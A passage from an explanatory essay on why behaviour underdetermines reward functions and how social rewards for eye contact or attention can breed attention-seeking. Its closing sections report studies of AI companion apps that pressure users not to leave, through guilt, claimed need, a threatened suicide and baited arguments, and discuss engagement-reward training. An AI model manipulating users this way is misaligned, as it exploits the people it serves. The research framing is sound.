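so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Any other constant has the same effect, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out.

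A robot with no preferences would be unlikely to play every afternoon, and Ng and Russell use a similar idea to choose among reward functions. They pick the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, and they add a penalty which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. These tie-breakers are sensible, but they come from the investigator and are not evidence about the learner. They also can't distinguish the four candidates for the clumsy robot, since under all four play beats sitting nearby by 2, and all four are non-zero for the same two acts.

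*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still needs extra constraints or a further selection rule to avoid constant rewards. One of its remedies requires a comparison policy that the investigator knows or assumes is much worse than the behaviour under study.

### Reward shaping

Constant rewards are at least easy to recognise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a much larger family of changes that leave the best policies as they were. Let the reward depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward function

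$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. To see why it is harmless, add up the extra terms over a lifetime, assuming that $\Phi$ is bounded and that life goes on indefinitely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, and everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The learner can't affect where it started, so the extra reward gives it no reason to change its behaviour.

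The girl and her aunt make this less abstract. Let $\Phi$ be 10 when the girl is with an adult and 0 when she is alone, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The added reward is then $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ when she joins an adult, $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ for each further moment together, and $0 - 10 = -10$ when they part. If she joins her aunt, stays for one more moment and leaves, the discounted sum is

$$9 - 0.9 \times 1 - 0.81 \times 10 = 0$$

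A psychologist who could observe these rewards would describe the child as thrilled by reunions, a little bored by company and distraught at partings. Without the added reward terms, the same child might enjoy company at a steady rate. If both versions of the child plan perfectly, they will make the same choices whichever house they are in and whichever aunt they are with. Crying at partings might distinguish them, but only if we treat it as a sign of reward rather than as another action the child can choose.

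Programmers use shaping to give a learner hints that speed up its training. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs to hints that aren't based on a potential. For example, a program learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus again and again. A bonus based on a potential would have subtracted as much when the bicycle moved away from the goal as it added when the bicycle approached. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless we assume something more about the environment, after any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number, the best policy under the new reward may be poor under the original one.

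### Harmless ambiguities

Rewards that differ by more than shaping can also fit the same policy in a given environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the complete set of rewards that fit, for several kinds of learner. The paper assumes unlimited data, so further observation would not remove the ambiguity that remains.

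Perfect learners reveal surprisingly little. If the robot always takes the best act, we learn that play beats sitting nearby but not by how much. A learner that makes mistakes reveals more, provided that it makes costly mistakes less often. The standard model of such a learner is "Boltzmann-rational". For a single choice with no further consequences, it takes act $a$ with probability proportional to

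$$e^{\beta r(a)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the clumsy robot would play on about 84% of afternoons, sit nearby on 11% and ignore the person on 4%. These frequencies reveal the gaps between the scores. But they are the same for all four candidate rewards, so they still can't tell us which one the robot has.

Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function can be changed in two ways without changing the Boltzmann-rational policy. One is shaping, and the other, which they call $S'$-redistribution, applies to actions with uncertain results. Behaviour depends on an action's average reward, so we can move reward from one possible result to another as long as the average stays the same. Suppose that when the girl shows her aunt a drawing, the aunt smiles half the time and otherwise studies it closely without smiling. The girl might get a reward of 2 for a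 smile and 0 for close study, or the reverse. Either way, showing a drawing is worth 1 on average, so she will show her aunt the same number of drawings.

This ambiguity does not matter in a fixed environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the learner is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits its behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order. Anyone who wants to predict the girl's behaviour with this aunt, or build a robot that behaves as well as she does in the same house, can use any of these reward functions.

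The behaviour of perfect learners fits more reward functions. These rewards all have the same best policies, but two of them can rank the remaining policies quite differently. The difference matters only when the best policy becomes unavailable, such as when the person breaks a leg and can't play, and the robot has to rely on its ranking of the other policies.

### Ambiguities that a new environment exposes

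The girls would behave differently with an uncle who smiles at every drawing but never looks at one closely. The girl who gets 2 for a smile would bring him everything she has made, while the girl who gets 2 for close study would soon stop bringing him drawings. Neither girl's reward function would have changed, but no record of their afternoons with the aunt would have shown that the two functions differed.

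Skalse and Abate give a starker example with a robot on a grid. The floor is slippery, so a robot that tries to move right goes right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way, and a robot that leaves one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge. One reward function gives 1 for any of the three rightward moves and −1 for any of the three leftward ones. Another gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for either rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, since $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$. Trying to go left earns an average of −1, and trying to go up or down earns an average of 0. The two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour while the floor is slippery. If the floor is dried, a robot that tries to move right always goes straight to the right,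 which earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second, so the robot heads right under the first and left under the second.

A dry floor gives the robot more control over the result of its actions. An agent also gains control as it becomes more competent. A young child who babbles at her parents gets a mixture of smiles, stares and indifference, while an older child can often get whichever response she wants.

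Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give an action any average value. Skalse and Abate add that even a small difference in the dynamics allows two such reward functions to disagree as much as their measure allows. The old behaviour also does not constrain rewards for results that could not happen before, as with the last four acts in the robot's table. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for environments with continuous states: behaviour in a fixed environment identifies the reward only up to shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never occur.

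These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that an investigator might do much better if true reward functions tend to be simple and the inference method favours simple ones. That preference could reasonably count against an odd reward, such as one that gives −1 for a straight move and 2 for a diagonal one, but it does not obviously favour any one of the candidate social rewards, which are all fairly simple. Skalse and colleagues point out that the strongest theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. This seems a fair assumption for social rewards, since most of the candidates concern how the other person responds.

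A change in how far ahead the learner looks can expose an ambiguity as well. The girl's extra rewards of 9, −1 and −10 cancelled because her discount factor was 0.9. If she grows more patient and it rises to 0.99 while the rewards stay the same, the short visit brings

$$9 - 0.99 \times 1 - 0.9801 \times 10 \approx -1.8$$

She now loses something on every such visit and may stop going. Skalse and Abate prove that a change of discount factor can produce the largest possible disagreement, just as a change of dynamics can. The problem is even worse if people do not discount at a constant rate. Much research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, which means a day's delay matters much more when it starts now than when it starts in a year. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour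 of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the right policy.

### Watching in several environments

If behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify the reward, an investigator can observe behaviour in several. Ideally, the inferred reward would be "disentangled", the term *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses for a reward that has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics we care about. Amin and Singh compare the investigator to an experimental psychologist who can rearrange a mouse's maze. They show that if the investigator can choose any environments, a small number will remove every ambiguity except an added constant or a change of scale, which are harmless.

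Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove something similar for learners that get a bonus for varying their choices, which makes them behave rather like Boltzmann-rational ones. Observing such a learner under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for two environments. In one environment, shaping leaves one unknown number for each state. Two environments have twice as many unknowns, but they share the same reward, which gives equations relating the unknowns. The investigator can recover the reward up to a constant when these equations determine all but one of the unknowns.

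Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) are more optimistic than Skalse and Abate. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they give conditions under which even a reward inferred in a single environment still works after small changes to the dynamics. Theorists can reach different conclusions partly because they allow rewards to depend on different things. Cao and colleagues, for example, consider only rewards that depend on the current state and action, which rules out the slippery floor trick, where the reward depends on which way the robot slides.

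In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of demonstrations this remedy needs. They first observe an expert in each available environment, then repeatedly choose the environment that should tell them most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, this needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

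Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that only the weights are unknown. The mixture of four social signals has this form. An experimenter can infer only the sum of the weights from the clumsy robot's three acts, but could eventually infer each weight from a robot that chose among all seven and occasionally made mistakes. So new choices can in principle help distinguish the candidates. But someone has to list the features first. If the robot's actual reward came from the warmth of a person's voice, and warmth was not on the list, the method would return the mixture of eye contact, attention, approval and wellbeing that best matched it. That mixture might then fail in the next environment.

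The theorems about several environments also assume that the reward stays the same while the investigator watches. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if the reward varies over time, the ambiguity can recur at every step, and tries to limit it by assuming that the reward changes only a few times. A hungry animal's reward for food changes within hours, and its reward for company may too.

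### Preferences or irrationality

Economists who study choices over time face the same difficulty, with beliefs as an extra unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a policy as the result of a discount factor, a reward function and the agent's beliefs about the outcomes of its actions. Different combinations can produce the same policy, so the policy alone doesn't determine any of the three.

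Suppose the girl breaks a vase. She may want attention and have correctly judged that this would get it, or she may want approval and have wrongly thought her aunt would find the crash funny. We could watch whether she learns from repeated attempts, but a child can be systematically wrong for a long time, and errors in a learned value function can look just like an unusual taste.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is a reward function, and $p$ is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if

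$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function is compatible with a person's policy $\pi$ if it is paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. Seeing the person in more environments need not help, because a sufficiently strange planner can account for the behaviour in all of them. Whatever policy an assistant adopts to help the person, there is some reward function, compatible with everything the assistant has seen, under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

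Most of these pairs are absurd, and the usual way to get rid of absurd hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. Applied to the girl, they are:

- She has zero reward for everything, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless of reward.
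- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes whatever brings the most reward immediately.
- She gets −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes whatever brings the least reward immediately.

The argument is short. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the girl's policy by applying the planner to the reward, which needs only a few extra lines of code. Anyone who has the policy can write down one of the absurd pairs with a few more lines. For the pair with zero reward, which we can write as $(p_\pi, 0)$, this gives

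$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra code. However sensible $(p, R)$ may be, it can't be much simpler than the absurd alternative.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even settle whether the girl loves or hates her aunt's visits. If we reverse both parts of the true pair of planner and reward function, the reward function becomes $-R$, and the new planner produces, for any reward function, the behaviour the old one would produce for its negative. The two reversals cancel, so the girl behaves exactly as before. Reversing two signs takes only a little extra code, so "she enjoys her aunt's visits and pursues them sensibly" and "she hates them and pursues what she hates" are about equally simple.

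Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge limits to this result. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, which need little code for operations such as reversing a sign, but nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable in general. Their further claim that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that a true account of human bias would need a lot of detail and that people often disagree about what is rational.

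Any psychologist would reject the idea that the girl hates her aunt's visits, using an assumption about what children are like. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption". They infer that people share many such assumptions, because we constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The theorem also covers only behaviour. A physiologist who can switch hunger neurons on and off has another kind of evidence, but she still has to make an assumption about which brain signals count as reward.

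Skalse and Abate examined how accurate an investigator's assumptions about a learner must be under the standard models. If the investigator wrongly assumes that the learner is perfect, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be right in any useful sense. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the investigator can still identify the best policy as long as the learner takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern its mistakes follow. But to recover the full ranking of policies, the investigator can be wrong only about how often the learner makes mistakes. A child who regularly breaks vases in the hope of a laugh does not meet even the weaker of these conditions, because her most frequent action is not the best one for getting approval.

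### From behaviour to words

These theorems assume an unlimited record of what the learner would do in every situation it can reach. Everyday descriptions are based on much less. An observer who says that a child likes company has watched the child on some afternoons and summarised what they saw in two words.

Skalse and colleagues prove a simple proposition that applies to the summary. Let $f(R)$ be the full record of behaviour that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $h$ be any rule for turning a record into a description. If two reward functions produce the same record, then

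$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad\text{implies}\quad h(f(R_1)) = h(f(R_2))$$

When several reward functions would produce the same behaviour, we can't identify the right one from a description based only on that behaviour, however perceptive the observer is. Two observers may describe the same child differently, but their differences add no information about the reward function, because both have seen only the behaviour.

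The summary also discards distinctions present in the behaviour. From a full record of the capable robot's afternoons, we could see whether it played or flattered, and learn something about the weights on approval and wellbeing. But "It likes social interaction" is true of both robots. It is arguably true of the one that breaks vases, and people could disagree about the one that watches videos of faces. A more specific phrase such as "it wants approval" would narrow the choice to one column of the table, although "approval" is as ambiguous as LeCun's "praise".

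An observer usually brings in knowledge from elsewhere. Someone who hears that a little girl likes company fills in the rest from knowing other children and from having been a child. They assume without thinking about it that she would prefer a game to a video of faces. These are normative assumptions of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and they probably work well for predicting what the girl will do. But the phrase doesn't contain them, so a programmer who starts from it has to write them all down, including whether approval should get more than twice the weight of wellbeing.

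## Rewards for eye contact and attention, and how they produce attention-seeking

A programmer who has to turn "likes social interaction" into code would probably start by rewarding something a sensor can detect, such as a pair of eyes pointed at the camera. A reward for attention is harder to write because attention happens inside another agent, and the code has to infer it from where a person looks, which way they face and whether they respond to what the learner does. A capable learner could get plenty of reward for eye contact with nobody around, and could often get the most reward for attention by being a nuisance.

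### A reward for eyes

A cue-based reward takes in an image, a sound or some other raw sensation and compares it with a stored pattern. For eye contact, let $m_t$ be how well the image at time $t$ matches a template of two eyes looking straight ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward could be

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_t > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ sets how close the match must be. Genes could plausibly specify a rule like this, because it needs no concept of a person. For the same reason, it breaks whenever something other than a person matches the template, as the household robot's looped video of faces does.

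Newborns prefer a face whose eyes point at them to one whose eyes point to the side, which such a detector could explain. Teresa Farroni and colleagues found this preference with both photographs and schematic drawings, according to *Premises of social cognition* (Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues, 2020). *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, which models how infants learn to look where others look, cites evidence that babies two to five days old can tell the two kinds of gaze apart.

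Researchers disagree about what the babies detect. Simon Baron-Cohen has proposed an innate mechanism that detects gaze direction. Farroni's team suggested a simpler explanation, that eyes looking straight ahead fit a general face template better because they are symmetrical. A programmer would write a different detector for each proposal, and the simpler one might respond to any well-placed pair of dark patches.

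Guellaï and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using a gaze that misses the baby but stays symmetrical. They showed 32 newborns, on average 47 hours old, a 75-second video of a woman talking. For half the babies, she looked straight at the camera. For the other half, she looked slightly above it, which left equal amounts of white on either side of her irises. The babies watched for an average of 58.6 seconds when she looked at them and 33.1 seconds when she looked over their heads. They then saw photographs of her and of a stranger. Twelve of the 16 babies in the direct-gaze group looked longer at the familiar woman, compared with six of 16 in the other group. Guellai and Streri (2011), in *Cues for Early Social Skills*, had already found with 24 newborns that babies recognise a talking face only if it looked at them. The comparison in that study was a gaze turned away from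 the baby.

The large difference in watching time counts against left-right symmetry as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out every simple detector, since eyes that look upwards usually show more white beneath the iris, and the team measured only the white to the left and right of it. The recognition result is weaker evidence because the babies in the direct-gaze group had watched the woman for nearly twice as long and so had more chance to learn her face.

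Direct gaze may not be enough by itself, either. In related experiments that Guellaï and colleagues summarise, newborns later preferred a woman who had looked at them and spoken, but not one who had looked at them in silence. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a systematic review, reports that newborns prefer happy expressions when the eyes are directed at them but not when they are averted. If these preferences reflect a reward, it may multiply cues instead of adding them. With $E$ for eyes and $V$ for a voice, a reward of $E \times V$ is zero for a silent stare or for a voice from the next room. It still doesn't require a person to be present, since every woman in the experiment by Guellaï and colleagues was a recording on a monitor.

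The evidence from older babies is mixed. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* compares infants at high and low risk of autism, and at four months only the high-risk group preferred direct gaze. The high-risk infants who had also been tested at birth spent about 58% of their looking time on direct gaze at four months, up from 47% at birth. This fits poorly with Heyes's summary, in which four-month-olds in general prefer direct gaze, and with the idea of a detector that works the same way from the first day. Like most of Heyes's evidence on attention, all these experiments measure looking, not reward.

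### Byrnes's person detector

Byrnes proposes that people have an innate drive to think about and interact with other people. He guesses that the mechanism starts with a brainstem circuit that detects more than eyes. This circuit would combine crude cues from sight, sound and smell into one signal that a person is present, and would draw attention to whatever triggered it. The cortex would learn to predict this signal. Since the steering subsystem receives some of the cortex's predictions, thinking about a friend might trigger part of the same response.

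Mirrors and photographs are good test cases for the detector because both show eyes. Byrnes reports that he still feels alone in a room with a mirror, and he doubts that photographs trigger the detector much in adults who are used to them. Videos seem to trigger it to some extent, since people watch other people on television for hours. He suspects that the detector relies heavily on movement and sound that the brain did not predict. A photograph doesn't move, and after years of practice people can predict their own reflection in complete detail. He also points to people's strong reactions when they first see themselves in a mirror that doesn't reverse left and right, where the reflection moves in an unfamiliar way, though he thinks this is only vaguely compatible with his account.

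The evidence for this idea is introspection and anecdote, and nobody has found the circuit. But the idea would change what the reward favours. A looped video would stop producing reward once the robot could predict every frame, so the robot would need new footage. A live person would usually produce more reward than a recording, which is an improvement. However, a surprising person would also produce more reward than a familiar one, so a robot that modelled its owner very well would have some reason to seek out strangers or to provoke the owner into doing something new. This effect might be small, because people are much harder to predict than reflections.

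### Kingsford's reward function for robots

Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, argues that robots will learn social skills only if they start with roughly the social cues that evolution gives babies. He chose four cues to reward: simple facial expressions, emotion in the voice, touch, and interaction itself. He left touch for later because some robots' bodies might invite more touching than others, which would inflate those robots' scores.

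His function uses one program that reads emotions from faces and three that read them from voices. Each program returns a list of numbers, one for each emotion. Let $x_F$ be the list for faces and $x_S$ the average of the three lists for speech. The reward at each moment is

$$r = k_F\,(w_F \cdot x_F) + k_S\,(w_S \cdot x_S)$$

The dot means that we multiply each emotion's number by a weight and add up the results. The weights in $w_F$ and $w_S$ set how good or bad each emotion is, and $k_F$ and $k_S$ set how much faces and voices count. The formula specifies what the robot measures, but Kingsford leaves all of these values as design parameters, so the designer must still decide whether an angry face is worse than a sad one, and by how much. He also describes a reward for the presence of people, which he recorded in his tests, but the printed formula has no term for it.

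The face program named the right emotion for 69% of test images, while the best voice program was right about a third of the time. To test the whole function, Kingsford collected 75 YouTube videos with search terms such as "debate", "crying" and "senate hearing", and cut them into 437 usable ten-second clips. Each clip got a human rating from −2 to +2 for how much a robot should be rewarded for having caused the scene. The function's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.49, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. The correlation was almost as high with video alone, but only 0.14 with sound alone.

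Neutral clips were the biggest problem. They scored −0.09 on average, slightly below the −0.03 average for clips the human rater considered slightly negative, though this difference could be chance because only 26 clips were rated slightly negative. The software often mistook forceful but neutral speech for anger or fear. A robot with this reward might therefore learn to discourage its owner from arguing about politics, even if the owner enjoys it.

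A moderate correlation with human ratings would be respectable if the function only had to score videos. But a robot in training, unlike the people in those clips, would be trying to raise the score, so it would search for situations where the score is high, including those where it is high by mistake. Kingsford hoped to observe people with real robots, but COVID restrictions prevented it.

Kingsford worries that a robot might keep surprising people or provoke nervous laughter, because either could score well without satisfying anyone. He also notes that the function can't distinguish an actor's expression from a sincere one, which suggests that the robot could score more easily by watching a television comedy.

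A robot could also avoid sad people. Suppose that at each moment it receives a reward of −0.5 for a sad face and +0.2 for a person's presence. Staying with someone who is crying then gives it −0.3, while an empty room gives it 0, so a short-sighted robot leaves. If the reward for presence is +0.8 instead, the robot stays, but it also has a reason to stop a happy person from going home.

Kingsford has a partial answer to this. He expects that a robot that looks far enough ahead will accept some bad emotions now for better ones later, as people do when they exercise. Such a robot might comfort the crying person, but it might equally find somebody cheerful if that is quicker.

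Kingsford also suggests that the function might help with the general problem of giving AI goals that match human values. People cooperate even though they have only outward signs of one another's feelings, so he infers that such signs may be enough for cooperation. He admits that his function is still a proxy. He also assumes that reading faces is what makes people cooperate. But people who read faces well can use the skill to deceive, and his formula may leave out whatever restrains most of them.

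### A reward for attention

A reward for attention needs more than a template, because the best evidence of attention is often a relation between what the learner does and what someone else does next. The inputs are the other person's gaze, posture and voice, together with a record of the learner's own recent actions. From these the code can estimate a contingency, which is how much more likely a response is when the learner acts:

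$$c = P(\text{response} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{response} \mid \text{no act})$$

Suppose the three-year-old's aunt is reading on the sofa. She looks up eight times out of ten when the girl calls her name, and once in ten in similar stretches when the girl is quiet. The contingency is $c = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. If humans have an inborn taste for events they can control, as Heyes suggests, this contingency would be rewarding by itself, but a rattle with the same contingency would be equally rewarding. To exclude the rattle, we could multiply $c$ by a signal $H$ from a person detector and give a reward of $H \times c$ whenever a response arrives.

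This is closer to what most people mean by social interaction. A photograph produces no reward, because it does the same thing whether or not the girl speaks. But the reward can still go wrong, since an aunt who listens carefully with her eyes on her book produces none. An aunt who never takes her eyes off the girl may produce none either, because her gaze is equally likely whatever the girl does, so $c$ is close to 0. A chatbot with a face and a pleasant voice could produce more reward than either aunt, because it answers every time.

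The most important problem is that the calculation leaves out how friendly the response is, so an angry aunt still counts as responsive.

### Why disruption draws more attention than good conduct

Attention-seeking is behaviour that persists because it gets attention, friendly or not. A reward for attention tends to produce this behaviour because busy people have much more reason to respond to trouble than to good conduct.

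Suppose that the aunt has something to do, and that carrying on with it is worth $B$ to her. If the girl does $a$, ignoring it would cost the aunt $L(a)$, in damage, worry or simply missing something good. The aunt will look up if

$$L(a) > B$$

A child who draws quietly is easy to ignore, so $L$ is near zero. A crash in the kitchen might mean a broken vase or an injured child, so $L$ is large. An attention reward therefore favours acts that are hard for the aunt to ignore, especially when she is busy, because a larger $B$ requires a larger $L$. A whine may get the aunt's attention on a lazy Sunday but not when she is on the phone, so the girl then has to do something worse.

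Disruption is also faster and more reliable. Suppose the aunt will notice a good drawing with probability 0.3, about ten moments after the girl finishes it, and will then give it 3 units of attention. She will notice a broken vase at once with probability 0.95 and give it 5 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected rewards are

$$0.3 \times 0.9^{10} \times 3 \approx 0.31 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95 \times 5 = 4.75$$

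The vase is worth about fifteen times as much. These numbers are invented, and a more attentive aunt would narrow the gap. But the delay also makes it harder to learn which act brought the attention, an effect not included in the calculation. When attention arrives at once, even a simple learner can tell which act caused it. By the time someone praises the drawing, the girl may have done a dozen other things, any of which could seem to be the cause.

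A simple learner finds these acts by accident, but a capable one can use its model of a person to predict which acts will get attention. It can work out that a parent won't ignore a cry of pain, that a homeowner won't ignore the smell of smoke, and that a curious person finds it hard to walk away from half a story. It may also predict that people get used to things, so that the third false alarm will get less attention than the first, and prepare something different. The learner can upset people without wanting to, because the upset is a by-product of the acts that get their attention.

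Some acts that are hard to ignore are delightful. A good joke has a large $L$ because the aunt would be sorry to miss it, so an attention reward could teach a learner to tell jokes as easily as to break things. Which it learns depends on what the people around it respond to and on what it is able to do, and a young child can knock over a vase before it can tell a good joke.

### Functional analysis of problem behaviour

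Behaviour analysts treat problem behaviour by changing what happens before and after it. In a test called a functional analysis, they put a person through several short situations and count how often the behaviour, such as hitting oneself or throwing things, occurs in each.

In the attention condition, an adult is busy and ignores the person until the problem behaviour occurs, then offers a few words of concern or mild disapproval. In the demand condition, the adult sets tasks and lets the person stop briefly after the behaviour. In the alone condition, nobody is there to respond. A play condition, with toys, frequent attention and no demands, serves as the comparison. If the behaviour is consistently most common in the attention condition, the analysts conclude that attention maintains it. They find this pattern in some people, which means that words most adults would intend as a reprimand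 reward the behaviour. In others, the behaviour is most common when it brings a break from work, or continues when nobody is there.

Two children may bang their heads in the same way, one to get attention and the other to escape a task, and an observer couldn't tell which was which without changing what follows the head-banging.

The test's results don't show how common attention-seeking is among children in general, because clinicians mostly use it with people whose behaviour is serious enough to need treatment. Many of those people have developmental disabilities that make it hard to ask for company in other ways. The test also doesn't isolate a reward signal, because the adult's attention usually combines a look, a voice and an approach, and sometimes a touch. Attention might also be only a secondary reward, which a child values because it tends to come with food and help.

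### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

AI companions, chatbots that companies sell as friends or partners, offer a way to test for attention-seeking in machines. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether users say goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

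The team then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app and then saying goodbye. The team repeated this 200 times per app and coded the replies to the farewell by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies used some form of emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used such pressure.

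About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye and continued the conversation.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with the team's own AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either a neutral reply or one of the same five manipulative replies from an imaginary app, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

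| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

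Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the polite one. The team found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the hint, and anger partly explained the increase in messages for all five tactics. The team also read 250 conversations that continued after the reply, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, but some called the chatbot creepy or weird. A reward based on the number of messages would count those complaints too.

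In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a bond with the user.

The last column of the table shows how planning further ahead might change a chatbot's tactics. If its reward were the amount of attention it gets and it planned only a few minutes ahead, any of the five tactics would get more reward than a polite goodbye. If it planned months ahead, grabbing the user or claiming to need them could lose more attention than it gained, because people say such replies would make them quit. It would still use the hint, which held people longest and had no measurable effect on their intention to leave. This assumes that people would do what they said they would do when asked about an imaginary app.

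Accounts from long-term users describe more extreme behaviour. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care, begged for love and made unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Some baited users into arguments, as one would expect if hostile attention were rewarded as much as any other kind. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences, so we can't estimate from these interviews how often companions behave like this.

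### Did an attention reward cause it?

The audit and the interviews show attention-seeking in the everyday sense, but not that attention maintains it. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, and mention optimisation of the model, instructions from developers and side effects of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as possible causes.

Imitation alone could lead a model to object when users say goodbye. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many clingy lovers. On three of the apps, the team talked to randomly chosen popular characters, whose creators may have written them to be possessive. A model that plays such a character well will object to goodbyes, whatever effect this has on the user.

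In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) recalls the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. The toy was very good at getting attention, but it had no reward function. Its designers had found out what people respond to and programmed the toy accordingly. De Freitas tells Karpas that he expects apps to use these tactics as long as they have an incentive to. But the incentive belongs to a company, which could act on it by writing a prompt, choosing popular characters or training a model with a reward, and users might see much the same behaviour in each case.

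At least one company, Chai Research, has used a reward close to attention. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a reward model on signs of engagement collected automatically from users' conversations. The chatbot then generated several possible replies, and they used the reward model to discard those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

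Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them, whereas one might expect it to have one of the highest if engagement rewards were the main cause. This is only weak evidence against that hypothesis, because Chai may have changed its system in the two years before the audit, and the other companies may use similar rewards without publishing them. A better test would train two copies of the same model, one with the engagement reward and one without, and compare how they respond when a user says goodbye.

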